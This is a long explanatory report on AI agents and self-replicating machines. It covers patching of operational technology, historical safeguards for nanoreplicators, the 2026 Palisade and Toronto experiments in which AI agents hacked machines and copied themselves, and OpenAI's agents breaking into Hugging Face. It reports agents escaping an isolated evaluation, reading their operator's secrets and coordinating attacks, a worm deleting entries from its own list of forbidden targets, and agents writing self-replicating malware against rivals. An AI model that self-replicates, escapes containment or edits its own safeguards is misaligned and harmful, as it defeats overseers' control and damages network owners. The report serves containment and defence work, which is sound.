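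### Quick patches and careful patches

AI also affects how soon operators need to install patches, the updates that close known flaws. The NSA and its partners report that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to turn public information about a flaw into a working attack. Rob Karas, whose team at CISA tests web applications, said at a conference that AI had gained remote control of an application and that three testers with 20 years' experience each could not work out how (MeriTalk, 2026).

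Patching quickly is risky, however, because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. The US director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage of a classified NSA network to the rush to patch flaws, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The White House gave a similar explanation for that month's wider run of failures, according to the Freedom Bunker blog post *Illinois Reveals Attempted Dam Cyberattack* (2026). Karas's team compared the outages with the previous 52 weeks and found only a slight increase. These figures give little support to the idea that hurried patching caused an unusual wave of failures, though they do not rule it out as the cause of particular ones.

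CISA discourages patching operational technology (OT) outside planned maintenance periods unless the risk of attack is exceptionally high. It makes an exception for gateways and remote-access systems, which it says operators should patch more often.

Suppose the next maintenance period is six weeks away, a successful attack would cost the utility $500,000, and an outage from a bad patch would cost $100,000. Patching at once, without tests, raises the chance of an outage by 5 percentage points, which adds an expected cost of $5,000. If attackers have a 2 per cent chance each week of exploiting a flaw in the internet gateway, the chance over six weeks is about 11 per cent. Waiting then has an expected cost of about $57,000, so the utility should patch at once. For a controller deep inside the network, the weekly chance might be 0.02 per cent. Waiting would then have an expected cost of about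 $600, so the utility should wait and test. AI would have to make an attack on that controller more than eight times as likely before patching at once became cheaper.

Removing connections therefore gives the utility time to patch carefully. Meanwhile, the utility can watch the controller more closely and block unnecessary traffic to it. The NSA advises testing every update away from live equipment, but CISA accepts that some operators cannot afford a test system and suggests they ask the manufacturer how it tests patches.

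Patches would also have done little about some of the weaknesses attackers used in 2026. A fully updated controller is still easy to take over if it is on the open internet with its default password. After the July attacks, the FBI and EPA recommended removing controllers from direct internet exposure, setting strong and unique passwords, and allowing only expected devices to communicate with them, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* (2026). A small utility with one IT employee should probably do these things first. Watters argues that even this is too much to expect without direct funding and shared regional help. As a security vendor, he has a commercial interest, but the staffing problem he describes is real.

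## Proposals for keeping self-replicating machines under command

A machine that builds copies of itself is harder to keep under command than a pump, which stays where its owner installed it, because one machine that stops obeying could become thousands. Engineers discussed this problem at length between about 1980 and 2006. Nobody has built the kind of machine they had in mind, which would gather its own materials and energy outdoors, so their proposals rest on calculation and on comparisons with living things.

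In 1980 a NASA study proposed factories on the Moon that would copy themselves. The designs kept a complete set of plans on board, as living cells do. But according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the study also described a factory whose computer would only manage operations controlled by workers on Earth, who would supply the information needed for copying.

In 1986, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described much smaller machines, "assemblers" that would build objects molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes his warning that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario is popularly called grey goo. Freitas calls it ecophagy, the consumption of living matter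 by replicators.

### The broadcast architecture

In 1992 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed keeping a self-replicating machine's plans outside the machine and broadcasting them to it. Drexler suggested the same idea that year. In this broadcast architecture, only the constructor, the tiny device that does the building, copies itself.

1. A central computer of ordinary size stores the plans and works out every movement needed to build a constructor.
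2. The computer transmits these movements one at a time, for example as pressure waves in the liquid around the constructors.
3. Each constructor carries out an instruction as it arrives, such as moving its arm one nanometre to the left, and does not store it.
4. By the end of the sequence, each constructor has built another one, which then follows the same signal. Ten full transmissions turn one constructor into 1,024.
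5. When the operator stops transmitting, the constructors have no next movement to make, and copying stops.

A replicator should stop when its control link fails, because the danger comes from its growth, whereas a wind farm should usually keep running. Someone who jammed the signal could then halt production but could not start an outbreak. Somebody would still have to collect the existing replicators.

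The safeguard depends on how much memory each constructor has. Freitas and Merkle report that in an earlier version of Merkle's design, each machine could store enough instructions to keep working until the next broadcast. More memory would let production continue through interruptions, but a machine that could store the whole plan could keep copying itself without further broadcasts.

Forged signals are a more serious weakness. Freitas and Merkle compare the broadcast architecture to a living cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to up to ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. But a virus reproduces by giving those ribosomes its own instructions. A forged broadcast could likewise make constructors build something harmful, including a version of themselves that carries its own building instructions.

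Authentication would block the forgery, but the constructors would probably be unable to check a code. Merkle called them "gutless wonders" because they could barely interpret a simple instruction. A larger receiver would have to check the instructions and pass on only genuine ones to the constructors, which would be kept in a sealed and soundproofed vessel.

### Special feedstock and generation limits

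The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, held a workshop in California in February 1999 to draft safety guidelines. The June 2000 version states that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It recommends keeping records that make copies traceable and building in several safeguards, including broadcast instructions, termination dates and dependence on an artificial "vitamin", a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature.

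A replicator that escaped without its vitamin would soon stop copying. An attacker could not get around this by sending radio or sound signals, and would have to steal or make the ingredient. But the dependence costs money. Merkle expected early assemblers to rely almost entirely on supplied compounds and later ones to make some of them wherever that was cheaper. Manufacturers could therefore remove the safeguard to save money, unless a rule required the machines to depend on at least one ingredient they could not make.

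A termination date stops a machine at a set time. A related safeguard would limit the number of generations. Each machine would carry a counter and set its copy's counter one lower, and a machine at zero could not reproduce. The choice of limit greatly affects the total mass of machines. Freitas puts the smallest plausible replicator at about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. If a population starting from one such replicator doubled in each generation, it would reach about 2 milligrams after 40 generations and about 2,000 tonnes after 80.

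The counter could also fail. If a fault froze it in one copy in a million, then after a million copies there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one had a frozen counter. Its descendants would keep multiplying after the others had stopped. The guidelines recommend encrypting any plans stored in a machine, so that a copying error would scramble them and leave the faulty copy unable to build anything. Encryption would not catch a mistake in the original design, because every copy would inherit it accurately.

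| Safeguard | Effect of a forged signal | Design error that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | Constructors copy themselves or build something else, unless a receiver checks the sender | Enough memory to hold the whole plan |
| Special feedstock | Copying still stops when the ingredient runs out | A natural substance works as a substitute |
| Generation limit | The counter resets, if the machine accepts such a command | A counter that does not count down |

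Freitas and Merkle recommend making replicators depend on both broadcast instructions and a special feedstock. As with backup radio links, the second safeguard adds little if both can fail from the same cause. Adding more safeguards does not help against a builder who wants a replicator to escape, because that builder will leave them all out.

In a later version of the guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) concedes that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most of them. Jacobstein also doubts that a complete ban would work, since even one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the few who ignored the ban. Freitas and Merkle prefer to ban only the most dangerous systems and regulate the rest. This seems sensible, because honest manufacturers would have little use for a machine that forages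 outdoors.

Such a machine would be hard to build. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, says the machine would have to combine five abilities in a tiny package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and interpreting its own plans, breaking down random chemicals into usable ones, and building copies of itself from them. A factory machine is unlikely to acquire all five by accident, but a skilled builder might combine them on purpose.

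### How much warning heat would give

Freitas tried to work out how quickly self-replicating machines could consume the living world and whether anyone would notice in time. The smallest replicator might copy itself in about 100 seconds. At that rate, one machine and its copies would use up all the carbon in living things after about 109 doublings, or roughly three hours, if nothing slowed them down.

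Heat would slow it down. Freitas assumes, following an estimate by Drexler, that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. For the total mass of living things, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth radiates more heat as it warms, so Freitas could calculate how much extra power would keep its surface at a given temperature *T*, in kelvins:

extra power = 2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

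The last number is the heat from sunlight, which alone would keep the surface of this simplified Earth at about 281 kelvins, or 8 °C. Warming it by 4 °C takes about 10¹⁶ watts. At that rate, the replicators would need 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, to release all their heat. This is how long the last doubling would take, in which they consume the second half of the living world.

Faster replicators would make the planet hotter. Replicators that finished the last doubling in about four months would heat the surface to 27 °C. Finishing it in 12 days would heat the surface to the boiling point of water, which would disrupt the chemistry they depend on. The warming would begin early. In Freitas's example of replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds and warm the Earth to 27 °C, heat starts to limit growth when they have converted only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and converting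 the rest takes about seven months.

The calculation leaves out greenhouse gases and treats the Earth as almost perfectly black. Freitas notes that more realistic values would make the heat easier to detect or the process slower. The energy per kilogram affects the result far more than these assumptions do. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. The last doubling could then take about 14 hours with the same 4 °C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

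Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, had several concerns about Freitas's paper but welcomed its hard numbers in a debate that had often lacked them. The estimate of 20 months seems too long. Freitas estimates that burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules, only a fifth of the heat in the calculation. Replicators could also use sunlight, but this would add little warmth because the ground would have absorbed most of that light anyway. With 10²³ joules, the 4 °C of warming could last only about four months. Half the fuel would be gone before the last doubling, so two months is a better estimate for that stage.

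Satellites could detect a hot patch of forest long before the planet's average temperature rose by 4 °C, so Freitas recommends continuous infrared monitoring. Replicators slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would act over many years, giving inspectors time to find them by sampling soil, water and air. Very slow ones might not keep up with plant growth. Freitas estimates that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year to outpace natural recovery.

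Heat would be a poor warning of replicators that float in the air and run on sunlight. Freitas calculates that they would go from blocking 1 per cent of sunlight, which instruments could detect, to blocking nearly all of it in only about three and a half hours. Dust sensors a million times more sensitive would add only about ten and a half hours of warning, because the replicators multiply so fast.

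Defenders would therefore need equipment in place beforehand. Freitas imagined dropping small machines with fine nets from a million sites, each stocked with 88 kilograms of them. These machines could not copy themselves, but they do not exist, and a million stockpiles would be hard to guard. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and critic of nanotechnology, called such a defence "outlandishly dangerous", according to Freitas and Merkle.

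### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that industry does not need self-contained replicators. Replicators were attractive because one machine could become two, then four, and soon provide enormous productive capacity. A factory could offer the same benefit with specialised machines fixed in place. Small ones would make parts, larger ones would assemble them, and the finished product could be another factory. None of these machines would need to move, rely on natural materials or carry plans for copying itself. Jacobstein compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb removed from its socket.

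Kurzweil (2006) objected that such manufacturing still involves hidden self-replication, and that grey goo remains possible. The objection is partly right, since a factory that makes factories can still multiply. But people would have to supply each new factory with materials, power and instructions, and could stop the growth by withholding any of these. They could not stop an escaped free-living replicator this way, because it would not depend on them for supplies.

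Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could deliberately build a dangerous replicator, and wrote that its construction "can and should be prohibited". They thought building one would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They worried more about weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from strategic competition.

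Their point about weapons is convincing, but a lack of incentive is weak protection. People have released computer worms for amusement, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology feared that irresponsible hobbyists might do the same with physical replicators.

### What a simulated outbreak would have to measure

Freitas called for an immediate moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves, but exempted software simulations as essential preparation. An agency could use a simulation to find out how late a response can start and still succeed. The simulation would have to include the doubling time, the detection delay, the removal rate and the limits on resources.

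Suppose the replicators double every six hours and sensors detect them when they weigh 1 kilogram in total. If the response takes another 24 hours to begin, they will weigh 16 kilograms by then. If they double every hour instead, they will weigh almost 17,000 tonnes.

In the slower case, the 16 kilograms are growing by about 1.8 kilograms an hour. Crews who can destroy 2 kilograms an hour will slowly shrink the outbreak. If they start an hour later, they face 18 kilograms growing by about 2.1 kilograms an hour, which is faster than they can destroy it. Freitas gives a similar rule for defensive machines. If a defender takes 10 seconds to disable a replicator that needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the defenders can hold back a population with 100 times their own mass.

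Resource limits would eventually slow the outbreak. For example, Freitas found that a shortage of sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long in some designs. The simulation should also include a map, because replicators that can grow only at the edge of an infested area spread more slowly than they would under exponential growth. Wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from a single site. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to about 40 minutes.

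Nobody can measure the doubling time of a machine that does not exist, and Freitas's estimates range from 100 seconds to several hours, so an agency should run the simulation across that range and look for responses that work in most cases. It could first test the model on a well-documented invasion by an insect or a plant. It can already measure part of the detection delay in an exercise, by sending a laboratory a harmless test sample and recording the time until someone with the authority to act gives an order.

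## Laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves across networks

AI agents copied themselves from one computer to another in two laboratory projects in 2026. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, released its results in May. In June, a team based mainly at the University of Toronto described a worm (a program that spreads through a network by copying itself) that used an AI model to plan its attacks. Both groups told their agents to spread and gave them deliberately vulnerable machines to attack.

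### Earlier worms and RepliBench

The Morris worm of November 1988 infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the major American research centres, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989). University experts removed it from most sites within two days. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled in number every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and infected more than 75,000 computers within ten minutes, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Both worms ran fixed code, so owners could stop them by repairing the flaws they used. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tested whether AI models had the skills to copy themselves, such as obtaining computers, stealing a model's files and installing them elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, according to *Language Models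 Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Palisade's test. RepliBench scored each skill separately, so it could not show whether a model would complete the whole sequence.

### Palisade's test

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs on their own servers. To copy itself, an agent has to transfer its weights and its harness (the software through which the model acts) to another computer and get both running.

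Palisade ran most of its trials on a single server, in two containers (walled-off software environments that behave like separate computers) joined by a private network. One container held the agent and the files to be copied. The other ran an undefended website that had one easily exploited flaw and stored the machine's login details. The prompt identified the machine to attack but not the flaw. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a test query.

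The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights. They installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, so none of them copied itself.

| Model | What it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
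| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

If refusals count as failures, the rates in the last column are lower, with GPT-5.4 succeeding in 15 per cent of its runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 7 per cent. But refusals are weak protection, because they depended on how the prompt described the task, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

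All three versions of Claude took control of the target in nearly every run they did not refuse. Opus 4.5 did so 37 times out of 37 but got a working copy only 6 times, usually because it could not get the installed model to respond. The rise in the success rate from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months therefore came mostly from getting better at installing the model, an ordinary software skill that AI companies are trying hard to improve. The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, so later models can probably do better.

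Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. Researchers saved each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and restarted it against a new target. The model succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second step and 6 of 94 at the third, again excluding refusals. In a harder version, the agent had to launch the next attack from the new copy without help, and Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

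In one run outside the containers, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped the run after the third copy, which was still able to attack. A single run shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

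In the international run, the machines had public addresses and the agent travelled between them over the internet, so the test was not isolated. The container network was not fully closed either. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this to it.

### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a mock company network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers running on a few real servers). The machines imitated servers, office workstations and small internet-connected devices, and ran many versions of Linux and Windows. Each machine had at least one known type of weakness, none had security software, and every machine could reach every other.

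The worm used an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, the kind of processor that runs AI models. The researchers released it from a single machine 15 separate times and let it run for seven days each time without human help. On average it correctly identified the weaknesses of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and put a working copy on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations. (The paper's introduction says the worm broke into 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure is the share of the machines whose weakness it had found.)

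Only 44 per cent of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most failures came from badly written attack code. Other copies of the worm made up for this by later retrying the machines where an attempt had failed. The worm could also use information newer than its training. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and with access to the published advisories, the worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. An owner who is slow to install a patch can therefore expect an AI worm to be able to use the published details of the flaw.

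The worm spread more slowly than older worms. It took about five days to reach half the network, and over a full run all the copies together added about one machine every eight hours. The number of copies at first grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially, possibly because computing power was limited. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, enough for each run to make about ten requests to the model at a time, so additional copies had to wait. A worm that captured many GPUs might speed up as it grew.

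Most of the copies were small programs that sent queries over the network to an AI model running elsewhere, so the design can extend to a camera or other device too weak to run a model. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could install the model on a machine with a GPU. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, though they had given it the administrator's login in advance.

A copy of the worm without its own model depends on a control link, just as a remote pump does. If defenders cut the link, the copy cannot plan its next attack. But the worm is designed to switch to another captured GPU if this happens, so defenders would have to cut off whole zones of the network, not just one machine.

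### How soon defenders have to remove each copy

Palisade's figures allow a rough estimate of the reproduction number, R. If a copy makes one attempt after another until somebody removes it, then

R = (survival time ÷ time per attempt) × success rate

If each attempt takes 50 minutes and 33 per cent of attempts succeed, as for Qwen3.6-27B, a copy that survives for two hours has time for 2.4 attempts. R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is then 2.4 × 0.33, or about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. If a copy survives for a day, it has time for 28.8 attempts and R is about 9.5. R equals 1 at a survival time of about two and a half hours, and the outbreak grows if copies last longer than that.

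Both inputs are less certain than they look. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives 50 minutes as the average time for a successful copy in the international run. This is close to the 54 minutes implied by the paper's total, and within the 30 to 60 minutes it gives for copies in general. But two in three attempts fail, and a failed attempt may end sooner. If failures took 25 minutes on average, R at two hours would be 1.2 and the outbreak would grow.

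The 33 per cent rate comes from just 16 successes in 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 47 per cent. That uncertainty alone puts R at two hours between about 0.5 and 1.1. The rate also covers only the first target, and a copy counted as a success once it answered a query, whether or not it could attack anything. At the success rate in the harder test of Qwen3.5-122B, 2 in 32, R would be 0.15 at two hours and 1.8 after a day, and defenders would have about 13 hours to remove each copy.

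So an agency cannot conclude from the example that two hours is safe, but the example does show how much removal time matters. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure that Air and colleagues cite from the security firm Mandiant. If a worm went undetected for that long, R would be far above 1 even with the lowest of these success rates, as long as the worm could find enough machines to attack.

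The formula assumes a supply of suitable machines. In Palisade's test every target was suitable and the agent had its name. On a real network a copy would waste time on machines that are well defended or have no GPU. If only one machine in 20 were suitable and the agent spent 50 minutes on each, a copy that lasted a day would make about 0.5 new copies instead of 9.5. An agent that could rule out unsuitable machines in a minute would waste much less time.

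Spread also slows as suitable machines run out. Once copies occupy 90 of 100 such machines, an agent that picks targets at random finds an unoccupied one only a tenth of the time, and an R of 9.5 falls to 0.95. The Toronto worm's copies avoided some of these wasted attempts by sharing which machines they had already taken. Network congestion can also limit spread. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had used up the bandwidth.

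Other omissions make the estimate too low. A copy might run several attacks at once, and the worm can reinfect a cleaned machine if nobody has fixed the weakness. Removing a copy should therefore include patching the machine.

Palisade has published a simulator that uses its test results to project how copies would spread over successive attacks, and the projections can depend heavily on the assumptions. The Decoder reports that in one scenario Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. One attempt every 45 minutes with an 81 per cent success rate would give about that number, but only if every copy attacked as well as Opus. In the actual test, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19 per cent of the time. If the copies succeeded at that rate, the same calculation would give about 65. Palisade calls its figure an upper limit and notes that the simulator never runs out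 of targets.

### Objections and replies

Several security experts thought the press coverage more alarming than the results. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by attacking them, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to the Guardian quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. O'Reilly expected much less impressive results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology in Washington, made the same complaint about the Toronto worm in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026). Agee said basic monitoring could detect the worm's network scans and repeated failed break-ins.

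Both groups acknowledge that their targets were easy. Guan and colleagues reply that they deliberately left out any means of concealment, so a criminal's version could be harder to detect. That is a fair warning, but neither experiment included defenders, so neither shows that such a worm would get past them. The weakness of the targets offers limited reassurance about infrastructure, because some of it is hardly better defended than Palisade's websites. The attacks on American water systems in 2026 succeeded against controllers that were open to the internet, some of them possibly with default passwords. However, neither group tested an industrial controller.

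File size is a stronger objection. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and moving them through a monitored network would create a lot of conspicuous traffic. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, argues in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the largest models currently need too much hardware to copy themselves. He worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary break-ins.

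Air and colleagues answer that AI companies move files of this size all the time, and that their agents used several transfer methods, so defenders could not look for a single pattern. This is convincing for a data centre but not for a waterworks. Over a cellular link of 10 megabits per second, 119 gigabytes would take more than 26 hours, and the traffic would stand out long before the end at a pumping station that normally sends a few readings a minute. But a worm built like the Toronto one would need only one captured GPU, perhaps in the utility's office, and a path from there to the pumps, so it would not have to send its model to the pumping station.

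Air and colleagues also concede that few servers on the internet have the right GPUs, and that finding ones an agent can break into is probably the main obstacle to spread outside a laboratory. They expect this to become easier as models get smaller. Qwen3.6-27B, which did better in the test than its much larger relative, runs on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

Experts also disagree about how much patching would help. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, told Live Science that it would not stop a worm that can look for another way in. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy, recommends the usual precautions, including prompt patching, strong passwords and two-factor authentication. The Toronto test supports Hutchins more, because the worm used known types of weakness that an owner could have fixed. But Vazdar is right that fixing one of them is no longer enough. David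 Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, calls the work a "wake-up call" in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, and adds that defenders can use the same kind of AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

These tests do not show whether an agent would start copying itself without an order, because Palisade measured only ability. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the success rate it measured rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure in their work.

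In a more recent test, described in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, several agents had orders to convert the same system into different programming languages, and none knew about the others. Within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to fight off their rivals. Their orders conflicted, but nobody had asked for self-replicating code. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic has since warned that self-replicating AI is coming soon, but calls the threat less novel than it seems. Older worms, however, did not appear as a by-product of a programming job.

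### Running such a test safely

An agency has good reason to run its own test. The two papers measured how fast agents spread when nobody removed them, so the survival time in the formula is still a guess. A test with a real defence crew could measure it on the agency's own type of network. The agency would have to contain the self-copying agent, and the Toronto team's precautions are a good starting point.

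The worm's code included a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack. On several occasions, the worm found the list and deleted the address it was trying to attack. A barrier outside the virtual machines still blocked the traffic. Guan and colleagues concluded that no safeguard should run anywhere the agent can reach. They put theirs in the hypervisor, the software on the physical servers that creates and controls the virtual machines.

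For stricter isolation, the test network should be physically separate, with its own servers and switches, no cable to any other network and no working Wi-Fi or cellular modem. Agents still need to download software for the test to be realistic, so the Toronto team stored a copy of the packages an agent might want and made it look like the internet. If the test includes breakers or pumps, they should be connected to dummy loads. Separation in software alone depends on many settings being right. A review after the Toronto experiments found a firewall rule that would have let a captured machine send some one-way traffic to the server hosting it. The team rated the risk as low, but nobody had noticed the gap while the worm was running. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also began in an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated.

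The agency can answer many questions without a working replicator. To find out whether the monitoring staff would notice a model being copied, it can send a file of random data the same size as the model. To time the response, it can use a marker program that only reports its location. These dummy payloads cannot show whether a copy would work or how it would react to defenders, so the agency should use them first and keep the live agent for those questions.

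The number of copies needs a limit that the agent cannot change. Hardware sets the firmest limit, since a network with five GPUs can run only a few copies of a large model. For small copies that use a model running elsewhere, the agency could require a launch permit from a separate computer, which would stop issuing permits after the tenth copy. The Toronto worm needed a permit to start, but the permit was meant to prevent a researcher from accidentally launching it outside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues warn that anyone could remove that check from the code, so a permit system can only supplement a hardware limit. Most of Palisade's container runs had a simpler control, in which the next attack began only when the researchers' own software launched it.

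An off switch should work even if the agent controls every computer in the test. The simplest is a mains switch for the servers and network equipment, on a separate circuit, beside a person whose only job is to watch. That person needs permission to use it without asking the scientists, who may want the test to continue. The power should also cut out automatically if the monitoring system stops sending signals. In Toronto, an automatic watchdog checked one of the main network traffic rules every 60 seconds and restored it if it had failed. A minute is much less than the 50 minutes an AI agent needs to copy itself, but the Slammer worm would have doubled seven times in that minute. It is safer to stop the test when a barrier fails than to repair the barrier while the test runs.

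After a test, the agency should treat every machine as infected, including those that look clean. The agent may have altered the logs, which is why the Toronto team also inspected each machine from outside for running copies and other traces. Investigators can keep images of the disks offline. Staff should then wipe the machines, reload the firmware and software from clean copies, and cancel every password and key used in the test. Before any machine goes back on a shared network, someone who did not take part in the test should compare the number of copies launched with the number found. If any copy is missing, the equipment stays disconnected. Scrapping inexpensive controllers may cost less than proving they are clean.

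An agency should also withhold its worm's code from publication and share it only with vetted researchers, because a thief could release the worm even if the test network contained it. Guan and colleagues withheld their worm's code and are setting up a process to share it in this way. Palisade published its test environment, prompts and run records, which lets others check its results. Guan and colleagues also want outside experts to review containment plans separately from the science. For a government test, that review should come before the first run, and the reviewers should be able to forbid the run.

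## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the federal guidance that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and a week after it ended, the company found out that its agents were responsible. In October, three US agencies published ten practices for preventing and handling such incidents.

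### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped their isolated environment and coordinated to attack outside systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never meant to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

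About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Failed attempts take an agent little effort, but defenders have to sort through all of them afterwards.

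The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to the test and let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
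| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI's command and control failed partly because warnings did not reach people who understood them and could stop the tests. In May, one internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant this was.

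The alert on 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the one on Hugging Face. The agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI linked the two attacks only when it found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files.

Stopping the models completely took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model and closely related models. On 29 July, they found another version still running. To halt a model, a company needs a complete list of where it runs, much as a water utility needs a list of its modems.

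### Detection delay and halt speed

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new rules. Automated systems inspect the models' activity, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when they detect something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

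On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access while trying to identify the author of a blog post. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It planned to start a new run rather than resume training the model involved.

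OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that engineers can find the gaps first. OpenAI has also built a central halt system called Control Room. Research jobs stop receiving model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report. The system is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

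The time during which an agent can do damage has three parts:

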